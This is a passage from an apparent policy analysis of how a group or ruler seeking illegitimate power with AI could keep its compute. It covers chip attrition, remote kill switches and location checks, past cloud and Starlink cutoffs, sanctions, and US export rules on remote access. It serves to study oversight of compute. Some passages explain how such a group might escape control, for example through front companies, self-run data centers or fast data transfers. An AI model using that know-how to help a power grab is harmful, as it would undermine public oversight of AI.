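The estimate is probably too high, because an interruption in a log doesn't always mean that a chip has died. All the chips in a training run have to work in step, so a single error can stop them all. Software then swaps out the suspect server and resumes from the last save. Meta's engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times in the 54 days. When technicians test the removed server, they may find that it only needs a restart or that a part has come loose. A chip can also stop using a damaged area of its memory and keep working with the rest, though Nvidia's monitoring software tracks these "retired pages" as a sign that a part may be about to fail. The same chip might also appear in the log more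 than once.

The ruler could also lose the use of chips faster than this estimate suggests. Meta could get replacements and expert help that the ruler would lack, and chips may fail more often as they age. The estimate also leaves out switches, power supplies and cooling equipment, and a failure in any of these could put many working chips out of use. Newer chip models may have quite different failure rates. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects anonymous fault data from its users to help predict failures, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't give any rates.

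The table shows how much the result depends on the assumption. The first row halves Meta's rate and the last doubles it.

| Chips lost per year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 96% | 87% | 79% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 18% | 82% | 55% | 37% |

Even at the highest rate, attrition is far too slow to stop a coup that takes weeks. A ruler who hoped to govern with AI for decades would eventually need new chips, but would have years to find another supplier. Hardware failures would also disrupt inference less than training, because a broken server would interrupt only the copies of the model using it. Technicians could also repair some machines with parts from others that had broken.

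The ruler would fall behind other countries before the machines wore out. If each year a rival doubled its compute and the ruler lost 9%, the ratio of the ruler's compute to the rival's would fall to about a tenth of its starting level in three years. This matters most to a group whose plan depends on having better AI than everyone else. A ruler who only needs to censor messages and watch opponents at home could manage with old machines for much longer.

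Without software updates, existing programs would keep working, but their bugs and security flaws would go unfixed. Once other users had published and fixed those flaws, foreign intelligence services or the ruler's domestic opponents could use them to break in.

### Could somebody switch the chips off remotely?

A remote off switch would remove most of the advantage of owning chips. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. It argues that built-in switches would "create single points of failure" that attackers could exploit. It also rejects the comparison with remote wiping on phones, because the phone's user controls that feature. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose the switches too, since foreign governments might not buy chips that the US government could turn off.

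Location checks are easier to reconcile with Nvidia's position. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes optional software that measures how long a chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's message was sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Internet signals take indirect routes and meet delays, so the method gives only a rough location, but that may be enough to identify the country. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

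Members of the US Congress want to make location checks compulsory for exported chips, mainly in response to smuggling into China. The version of their Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text doesn't require the inspections to be unannounced.

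The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes his account from an MIT Technology Review interview, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)), but Congress had not yet passed them.

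The act would do little against a ruler whose chips were where their export licence allowed. A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is being used for, and it can't stop the chip from working. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the draft bill prohibits features that could disable chips without due process and postpones intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

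Foster wants to go further. Before the current debate, he told Reuters that regulators should prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If the licence had to be renewed, a government could cut off a group that owned all its machines by refusing to renew it. This might take effect within days, whereas withholding spare parts would take years. But the rule would probably work only on chips built or updated to enforce it, and the millions of chips that companies and governments already own would keep running without a licence.

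## What happened when providers cut customers off?

No provider is publicly known to have switched off a power seeker's AI. But companies have withdrawn cloud storage, web hosting, office software and satellite links from customers ranging from a small website to an army.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. From 2022 it used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions, and the project's informal goal was "a million calls an hour". In *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972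 Magazine, the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Other sources said that the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

The project began with a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft's engineers then helped build a separate area within Azure for the unit. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that the company didn't know about the surveillance.

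The unit probably could have avoided depending on Microsoft for storage. One source said that moving the data to Azure cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. That is plausible, because the recordings reportedly came to at most 8,000 terabytes. Large hard disks hold about 20 terabytes each, so 400 would have held one copy and 1,200 would have held three. An intelligence agency with a big budget can buy that many disks, which would fill only a few racks, though the unit also wanted Azure's computing power and hoped to store far more later.

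Sariel went ahead even though Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in a 2022 legal opinion that European supply-chain laws might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The ministry noted that French and German companies had to check their supply chains for human rights violations. The Netherlands, where most of the data would be stored, was preparing a similar law.

For roughly three years nobody stopped the project. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military by May 2025 and said it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. The turning point was the joint investigation, which drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Events then moved much faster:

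- **6 August 2025:** The Guardian and its partners published their findings.
- **Early August:** Within days, the unit apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands.
- **15 August:** Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.
- **About 18 or 19 September:** Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had broken its terms of service.
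- **25 September:** Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services.

Microsoft announced a cutoff 50 days after the Guardian published its report. Its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but it had to establish the facts without opening the customer's files. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the customer's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

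Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported a claim that local management hadn't been fully open about how the Defence Ministry used Microsoft's systems. If the claim is right, a provider's local office may be a poor source of warnings when the customer is its own government.

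### How much did Unit 8200 lose?

Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions for cloud storage and AI, and Smith wrote that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Fabian noted in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* that the rest of the military kept its other Microsoft services. According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, Microsoft imposed no further sanctions on the military or the ministry at that stage.

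Military officials told Israeli journalists that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, so it lost no information and suffered no operational damage. They had an obvious reason to say this, but *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, also cites sources who described a large data transfer in early August. Those sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the Guardian's questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the data went there.

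We can check whether such a quick move was possible. Suppose that the unit moved all 8,000 terabytes in a week:

- 8,000 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 64,000 terabits
- 64,000 terabits ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 0.106 terabits, or 106 gigabits, per second

A large data center can provide a connection that fast, though an ordinary customer might not have one ready. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer would have taken 74 days, and Microsoft would have acted before it finished. The unit may also have started early, since the reporters had asked the military for comment before publishing. Or it may have moved only part of the collection.

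A 2026 court filing is hard to reconcile with the claim that no information was lost. American prosecutors want to use six recorded phone calls from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, in their case against a man from Gaza whom they accuse of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Copies exist, but the court has not ruled on whether prosecutors can use them. The filing doesn't show how much else is out of reach, and the Shin Bet is a different agency from Unit 8200.

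In the longer term, the cutoff led the military to move away from Microsoft. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence computing units had shifted a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale. Amazon and Google already had a large Israeli government contract called Nimbus, which in Globes's view makes it harder for them to withdraw. Microsoft finished its review in June with its factual findings unchanged. It promised new controls, including more ways for employees to raise concerns anonymously, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*.

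For a power seeker, the three years matter more than the 50 days. The unit had time to build the system and use it through most of a war before Microsoft acted, and Microsoft acted only because insiders talked to journalists. A coup that took two months, including preparation, could be over before a similar review finished. A ruler who needed the compute indefinitely would be more exposed, because insiders would have years to leak.

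### Two websites that lost their hosts

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing secret American diplomatic cables. It had rented servers from Amazon after attackers flooded its Swedish host with traffic. On 30 November, staff of Joe Lieberman, the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about the site. Amazon stopped hosting the site the next day.

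Amazon denied that it had acted because of a government inquiry. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it didn't own and by putting people at risk. Lieberman had no power to order the removal, and no court had considered the matter. Whatever Amazon's reasons were, it already had a contractual ground and didn't need to investigate, because anyone could read the cables online. The case shows how quickly a provider can act under those conditions.

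WikiLeaks was back on Swedish servers within about a day. The company that managed its main web address then withdrew, and WikiLeaks lost the address. It soon had a new one in Switzerland, and supporters put up hundreds of copies of the site. The cables were text that would fit on a memory stick, so almost any host in the world could have served them.

Losing its payment companies hurt WikiLeaks much more, because there were thousands of web hosts but only a few ways to take card payments from around the world. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all stopped processing donations that December. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to focus on raising money.

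Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, had a harder time replacing Amazon. On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Amazon gave Parler final notice that it would suspend its account because Parler couldn't adequately remove posts that encouraged violence. Amazon had been sending Parler examples of such posts for several weeks. The suspension took effect just before midnight Pacific time the next day.

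Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had expected to be offline for up to a week. He said the company had avoided relying on Amazon's own software so that it could move. But other suppliers left at about the same time, including the companies that handled its email and text messages. Large hosting companies didn't want it, and Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores. Parler returned on 15 February, after five weeks offline, with the help of SkySilk, a small hosting company in California. Many of its users had gone elsewhere by then.

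Parler also asked a federal court in Seattle to make Amazon restore the service. It argued that Amazon had to give it 30 days to correct any breach and had conspired with Twitter, another Amazon customer, to remove a competitor. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, when Parler had already been offline for ten days. She found that the contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules, that Parler had not denied breaking them, and that there was very little evidence of a conspiracy. Her decision covered only whether to restore the service while the case continued, but a customer that needs its machines back within days usually needs that kind of temporary order.

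### Companies and officials under sanctions

Providers sometimes cut off customers because governments have sanctioned those customers. It is then hard to tell how much of the harm came from losing the provider, since banks, shippers and other suppliers often stop serving the customer too.

Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank, is the most extreme example. The United States imposed full sanctions on both banks on 6 April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an Amsterdam court declared the Dutch bank bankrupt on 22 April. It still had enough assets, but it couldn't operate once other banks stopped handling its payments and technology suppliers, including Microsoft, withdrew their services. It is unclear whether it would have survived losing only its computer systems, because it had 16 days to replace almost everything at once, and every potential supplier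 had reason to fear the same sanctions.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, recovered much sooner. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams messaging and meeting software. Nayara said it had received no notice and had paid for its licences in full. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, before the court had ruled.

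Losing email for eight days was a serious nuisance, but the refinery kept operating throughout because its pumps run on other systems. It reduced production that summer mainly because ships and buyers were avoiding it. The company was also better placed in India than Amsterdam Trade Bank had been in the Netherlands. EU sanctions don't bind Indian companies, so a local provider was free to take over, and Microsoft had a large Indian business to protect.

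In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft disputes part of this story, saying that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection and never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. That leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff switched off the mailbox. Either way, only one official lost his account, so the cutoff was much smaller than some European politicians later suggested. The court nonetheless decided to reduce its exposure, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source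 package from Germany.

Russian companies had the longest warning. In March 2022 Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia, and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new cloud customers there, but many existing customers kept their services. In March 2024 Microsoft told Russian businesses that it would suspend their access to dozens of cloud products on 20 March to comply with EU sanctions, then postponed the suspension to the end of the month.

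By then customers had had two years to move to Russian providers such as Yandex, VK and Selectel. The first weeks after the invasion had been harder. The newspaper Kommersant reported in March 2022 that the government feared running out of data storage within about two months, and that officials were discussing whether to take over equipment that departing foreign companies had left behind. Even fairly ordinary computing was hard to replace when a whole country needed it at once. But no general collapse followed, and Russian providers gained many customers.

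### Starlink on the battlefield

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the clearest example of a private provider affecting troops in the field. It supplies communications rather than compute, but an army that uses it depends on SpaceX much as a customer depends on a cloud company. SpaceX can remotely cut off a single terminal or every terminal in an area.

Ukraine began using Starlink within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and its forces came to rely on it to send orders, watch video from drones and direct artillery. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. According to Reuters' sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service, soldiers lost contact with each other, drones stopped sending pictures and artillery crews struggled to find their targets.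 A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, a town in the Kherson region, failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine took the town a few weeks later, so if the account is right, the cutoff delayed the advance but did not stop it.

In early 2026 SpaceX acted against Russian forces. It doesn't sell Starlink in Russia, but they had obtained many terminals through other countries and were using them in occupied Ukraine. They had also begun mounting terminals on attack drones, which made the drones hard to jam and let operators steer them over long distances. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help in late January.

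SpaceX first made terminals stop working if they moved too fast, which hampered the drones. Musk said on 1 February that the measures seemed to have worked. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals, and from about 5 February SpaceX blocked those in Ukraine that weren't on it. Ukraine had to tell SpaceX which terminals belonged to its own soldiers and civilians because the two sides' trenches were often only a few kilometres apart, so a terminal's location didn't show which army was using it. Some Ukrainian users who hadn't registered in time also lost service.

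Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called the result a catastrophe for the Russians and said their assaults had stopped in many areas. He was speaking for one side in a war, but some independent evidence suggests the block had an effect. Russian military bloggers complained about lost communications. An AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine had retaken 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gains since the summer of 2023. The institute thought Ukrainian troops were probably taking advantage of the block.

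Part of the gain may have had other causes. Around the same time, the Russian government was slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its own soldiers used heavily, and Ukraine might have attacked anyway. Russian units turned to radio links, cables and slower Russian satellites. They didn't have to surrender or withdraw from the front as a whole, and the war continued. We can reasonably conclude only that losing Starlink disrupted Russian operations for some weeks and helped Ukraine make local gains.

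### Why some cutoffs did more damage

Advance warning helped customers only if they could act on it. Unit 8200 had about six weeks between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's decision, and it seems to have used the first few days to move its data. Parler had a little over a day's warning. Even another month might not have saved Amsterdam Trade Bank, because it would still have needed suppliers willing to deal with a company under American sanctions.

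Having portable data didn't guarantee a quick recovery either. WikiLeaks and Parler could both take their material elsewhere, but WikiLeaks was back in about a day while Parler needed five weeks, mainly because WikiLeaks had a Swedish host ready to take it back. Nayara found an Indian provider just as quickly, and Unit 8200 reportedly expected Amazon to accept what Microsoft had rejected. A customer recovers fastest when a rival provider, or one in another country, doesn't share the first provider's objection. When every provider faces the same law or public anger, the customer may not find a replacement.

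How long the customer can go without the service also matters. A refinery can manage without email for a week, while an assault unit that loses its drone pictures for an hour may lose the battle. A ruler who had replaced officials and police with AI would be more like the assault unit than the refinery.

These cases are probably a limited guide to AI because none of the customers needed a cluster comparable to those that leading AI developers use. They needed web servers, storage, email or an internet connection, which many companies sell. Their fairly quick recoveries therefore understate how much a cutoff would hurt a ruler with 100,000 chips or a developer in the middle of a large training run. They understate it less for a group that needs only a thousand chips. Such a group might even move more easily than Unit 8200 did, because a trillion-parameter model is about one four-thousandth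 the size of the recordings the unit reportedly held.

The record is also biased in the other direction, making providers look better at catching misuse than they are. We know about these cases because a provider acted or a journalist found out, so customers who broke the rules without anyone noticing are missing. Unit 8200 would have been missing until August 2025.

The table compares the cases. Several of the recovery times are approximate, because customers rarely publish a full account of what they lost.

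| Customer and provider | Who decided, and why | Notice | What stopped | Recovery | Where the customer went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon (2010) | Amazon, citing its terms after a senator's staff called | A day at most | Web hosting | About a day | Its former Swedish host, then hundreds of copies |
| Parler, Amazon (2021) | Amazon, over posts encouraging violence | Just over a day, after weeks of complaints | The whole network | Five weeks | SkySilk, a small American host |
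| Russian businesses, Microsoft (2022–2024) | Microsoft, first over the invasion and then under EU sanctions | Two years of signs, then a few weeks | New sales, later dozens of cloud products | Varied, with no general collapse | Yandex, VK, Selectel and others |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, Microsoft and others (2022) | Suppliers and other banks, after US sanctions | Days | Payments and computer systems | None: bankrupt in 16 days | Nowhere |
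| Ukrainian troops, Starlink (2022, disputed) | Musk, according to Reuters | None | Coverage in parts of the south | Unclear; Ukraine took the town weeks later | No equal substitute |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor, Microsoft (2025) | Disputed, after US sanctions | Up to three months after the sanctions | One official's email | Quick | Proton |
| Nayara Energy, Microsoft (2025) | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Email and Teams | Eight days | Rediff, until Microsoft restored service |
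| Unit 8200, Microsoft (2025) | Microsoft, over mass surveillance | About a week, after six weeks of public scrutiny | Some storage and AI services | Officials claimed no damage, but some originals are reportedly out of reach | Reportedly Amazon |
| Russian troops, Starlink (2026) | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | Days | Terminals not on Ukraine's list | Weeks of disruption | Radio links, cables and Russian satellites |

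## How far do export controls and sanctions reach into data centers already running?

Microsoft cut off Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara Energy after governments sanctioned them. The United States could sanction a group seeking power too, and it has other options because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and run many of the data centers abroad. It can block new chip shipments to the group, attach conditions to those it allows, or forbid companies to serve a named person.

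| Power | Legal basis | How fast it works | Effect on a data center already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and BIS's rules | BIS can block a sale within a day | None at first, then no growth and few replacements |
| Attach conditions to licensed chips | The same | Conditions apply from delivery, but BIS has to discover a breach | Limits on who may use the chips |
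| Stop service to a named person | Sanctions under emergency-powers law | Usually the same day | The provider closes the account |

### Following the chip or following the person

The Export Control Reform Act lets the president control exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. It also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which give an item a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. American rules therefore still apply to an Nvidia chip after its first sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence and for which buyers.

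In guidance from May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS can also put a foreign company on an export blacklist, but S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

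Refusing new chips wouldn't stop a running data center, which would lose machines only slowly as they failed.

Licence conditions can affect a data center while it is running. For example, a BIS rule on selling certain chips to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), requires the buyer to check its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. But BIS learns of a breach only if somebody reports or detects it. Fines and prosecutions can then frighten a company that does business in the United States, but a foreign ruler would probably worry more about losing the next shipment of chips.

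Sanctions rest on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names of people and companies that Americans may no longer deal with. A cloud company must stop serving them at once, unless OFAC allows time to wind the business down. This applies whether or not renting out a computer counts as an export. The sanctions also cover any company that the named people own at least half of, so a ruler who rented through a front company would need to hide who owned it.

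US sanctions mostly bind American people and companies, so a foreign provider with no American parent might keep serving a sanctioned ruler, although the US government could then sanction the provider too. US export controls apply to the chips no matter who owns them, but they do much less to restrict who rents them.

Export controls and sanctions are not much use against a power seeker inside the United States. An American executive with American staff and a data center in Texas exports nothing, and emergency sanctions require a threat that comes largely from abroad. If the power seeker were the president, BIS, which administers export controls, and OFAC, which administers sanctions, would answer to him.

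### Why renting a chip isn't exporting one

BIS has long treated rented computing as a service. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position to three advisory opinions, each of which answered a question about particular facts:

- In 2009 BIS concluded that a company supplying computing capacity isn't the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to produce controlled data and send it abroad.
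- In 2011 it concluded that a provider doesn't need export licences for foreign IT staff who can see such data on its network.
- In 2014 it concluded that customers who use a program in the cloud, without downloading it, don't receive an export.

As a result, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that this would increase China's total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%, which implies that China has roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents of its own.

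The bill that IAPS analysed would let BIS require licences for remote access as well as for shipments. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga said in support, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee.

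The bill still appears to be in the Senate, where an earlier version stalled after the House passed it in September 2024. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the new version in late June 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to put three chip-control measures into the annual defence bill, but the Senate bill was not among them (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

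The House text would give BIS broader powers than the Senate text. It would let BIS control remote access by any foreign person if the commerce secretary decided that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also requires a demonstrated risk and expires after ten years.

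If a ruler in a country friendly to Washington rented American chips to track political opponents, BIS could act under the House text but not under the Senate text. The Senate text lists surveillance designed to undermine human rights as an example of a serious risk, but BIS still couldn't act because the ruler's country isn't on the list.

IAPS also objects that the Senate text covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent basic machines and install their own software. A Chinese company could escape the law by training the same model on the same chips through a managed platform, where the provider supplies the tools for training and running models. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms, including any service that lets customers train, adjust or operate an AI model.

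The House text seems to go further by covering finished software. IAPS points out that this could give BIS clear authority over who may use an American AI model, and it advises Congress to set careful limits if it wants BIS to have that authority.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put an interim rule into force on 19 November 2026, before the Senate acted. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

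The rule closes part of the gap by controlling the chips instead of the rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to certain foreign-based companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

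BIS defines significant as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100:

- 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,800 units per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data center can therefore rent about 760 H100s to Chinese customers without crossing the limit. By the earlier estimate, that many chips might run 4,000 to 40,000 agents, enough for a small group's preparations but far too few to replace a government. BIS counts data centers as one if they are linked and share their work and data, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

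The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a company bought chips for a hospital network and later rented them to Chinese customers, that change of use could require a licence, even if the chips had a new owner by then. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus using access to future chips to influence how owners use the chips they already have, which works best on owners who plan to expand.

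Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not end it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step towards closing loopholes that China had used for years.

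The limit on renting doesn't apply to a power seeker from a country that isn't under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, so local providers there may find it harder to expand.

### How the United States gave up leverage over the UAE

Licence conditions give a government leverage only while the buyer needs licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that Commerce had first pressed the UAE to keep its promises to invest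 in America.

American leverage was then probably near its highest. By early July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of the 100,000 chips a year it had hoped for, so it had a strong reason to keep to the conditions.

On 10 July the US government announced that it was dropping the licence requirement. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, listed G42, its cloud company Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE among those that could now get AI chips without a licence. The rule, published on 14 July, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category that includes longstanding NATO allies. American companies such as Microsoft presumably no longer need the kind of licence they needed for their Emirati data centers in 2025.

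G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers also ended, because only the licenses had imposed those limits. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, which would give Washington more oversight.

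Just Security suggests that the administration wanted to get investment moving again and reward an ally in the war with Iran. It adds that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm. Whatever the administration's motives, the case is strong evidence that a home state may give up leverage for reasons largely unrelated to how anyone uses the chips.

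About four months later, the November rule restored the limit on Chinese customers in another form, since it applies worldwide and so presumably covers the UAE. It didn't restore the other conditions.

What could Washington still do about chips that have already been delivered? Suppose that a ruler whose country had the same favoured status used its chips to seize unlawful powers:

- **End the favoured status.** BIS could require licences again and refuse them. The chips already installed would keep running.
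- **Use the rules on transfers.** The ruler would still need to follow American rules when sending chips to another country or giving them to certain new users. A separate rule forbids people to use or service an item if they know that somebody exported it illegally, but that wouldn't apply to chips that arrived lawfully.
- **Sanction the ruler.** Any American company running the data center would have to stop serving the ruler, probably within a day. If a local company ran it, the machines could continue while the company lost access to American banks, spare parts and software updates.

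Who operates the chips therefore matters more than who approved their export. A ruler could lose access overnight to chips in a data center run by Microsoft, but might keep using most of the same chips for years if the ruler's own company ran them.

### What the government did about Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, which were already running as a service. The order didn't take away any of the company's compute.

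Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

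Anthropic itself decided to stop serving Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says it had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it did this because it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

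The letter may not even have covered ordinary use of the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts that needed a licence: sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. When a user in Paris types a question, they get an answer, but the weights stay where they are. IAPS thinks it is unclear whether this required a licence, although Anthropic evidently assumed that it did.

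The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

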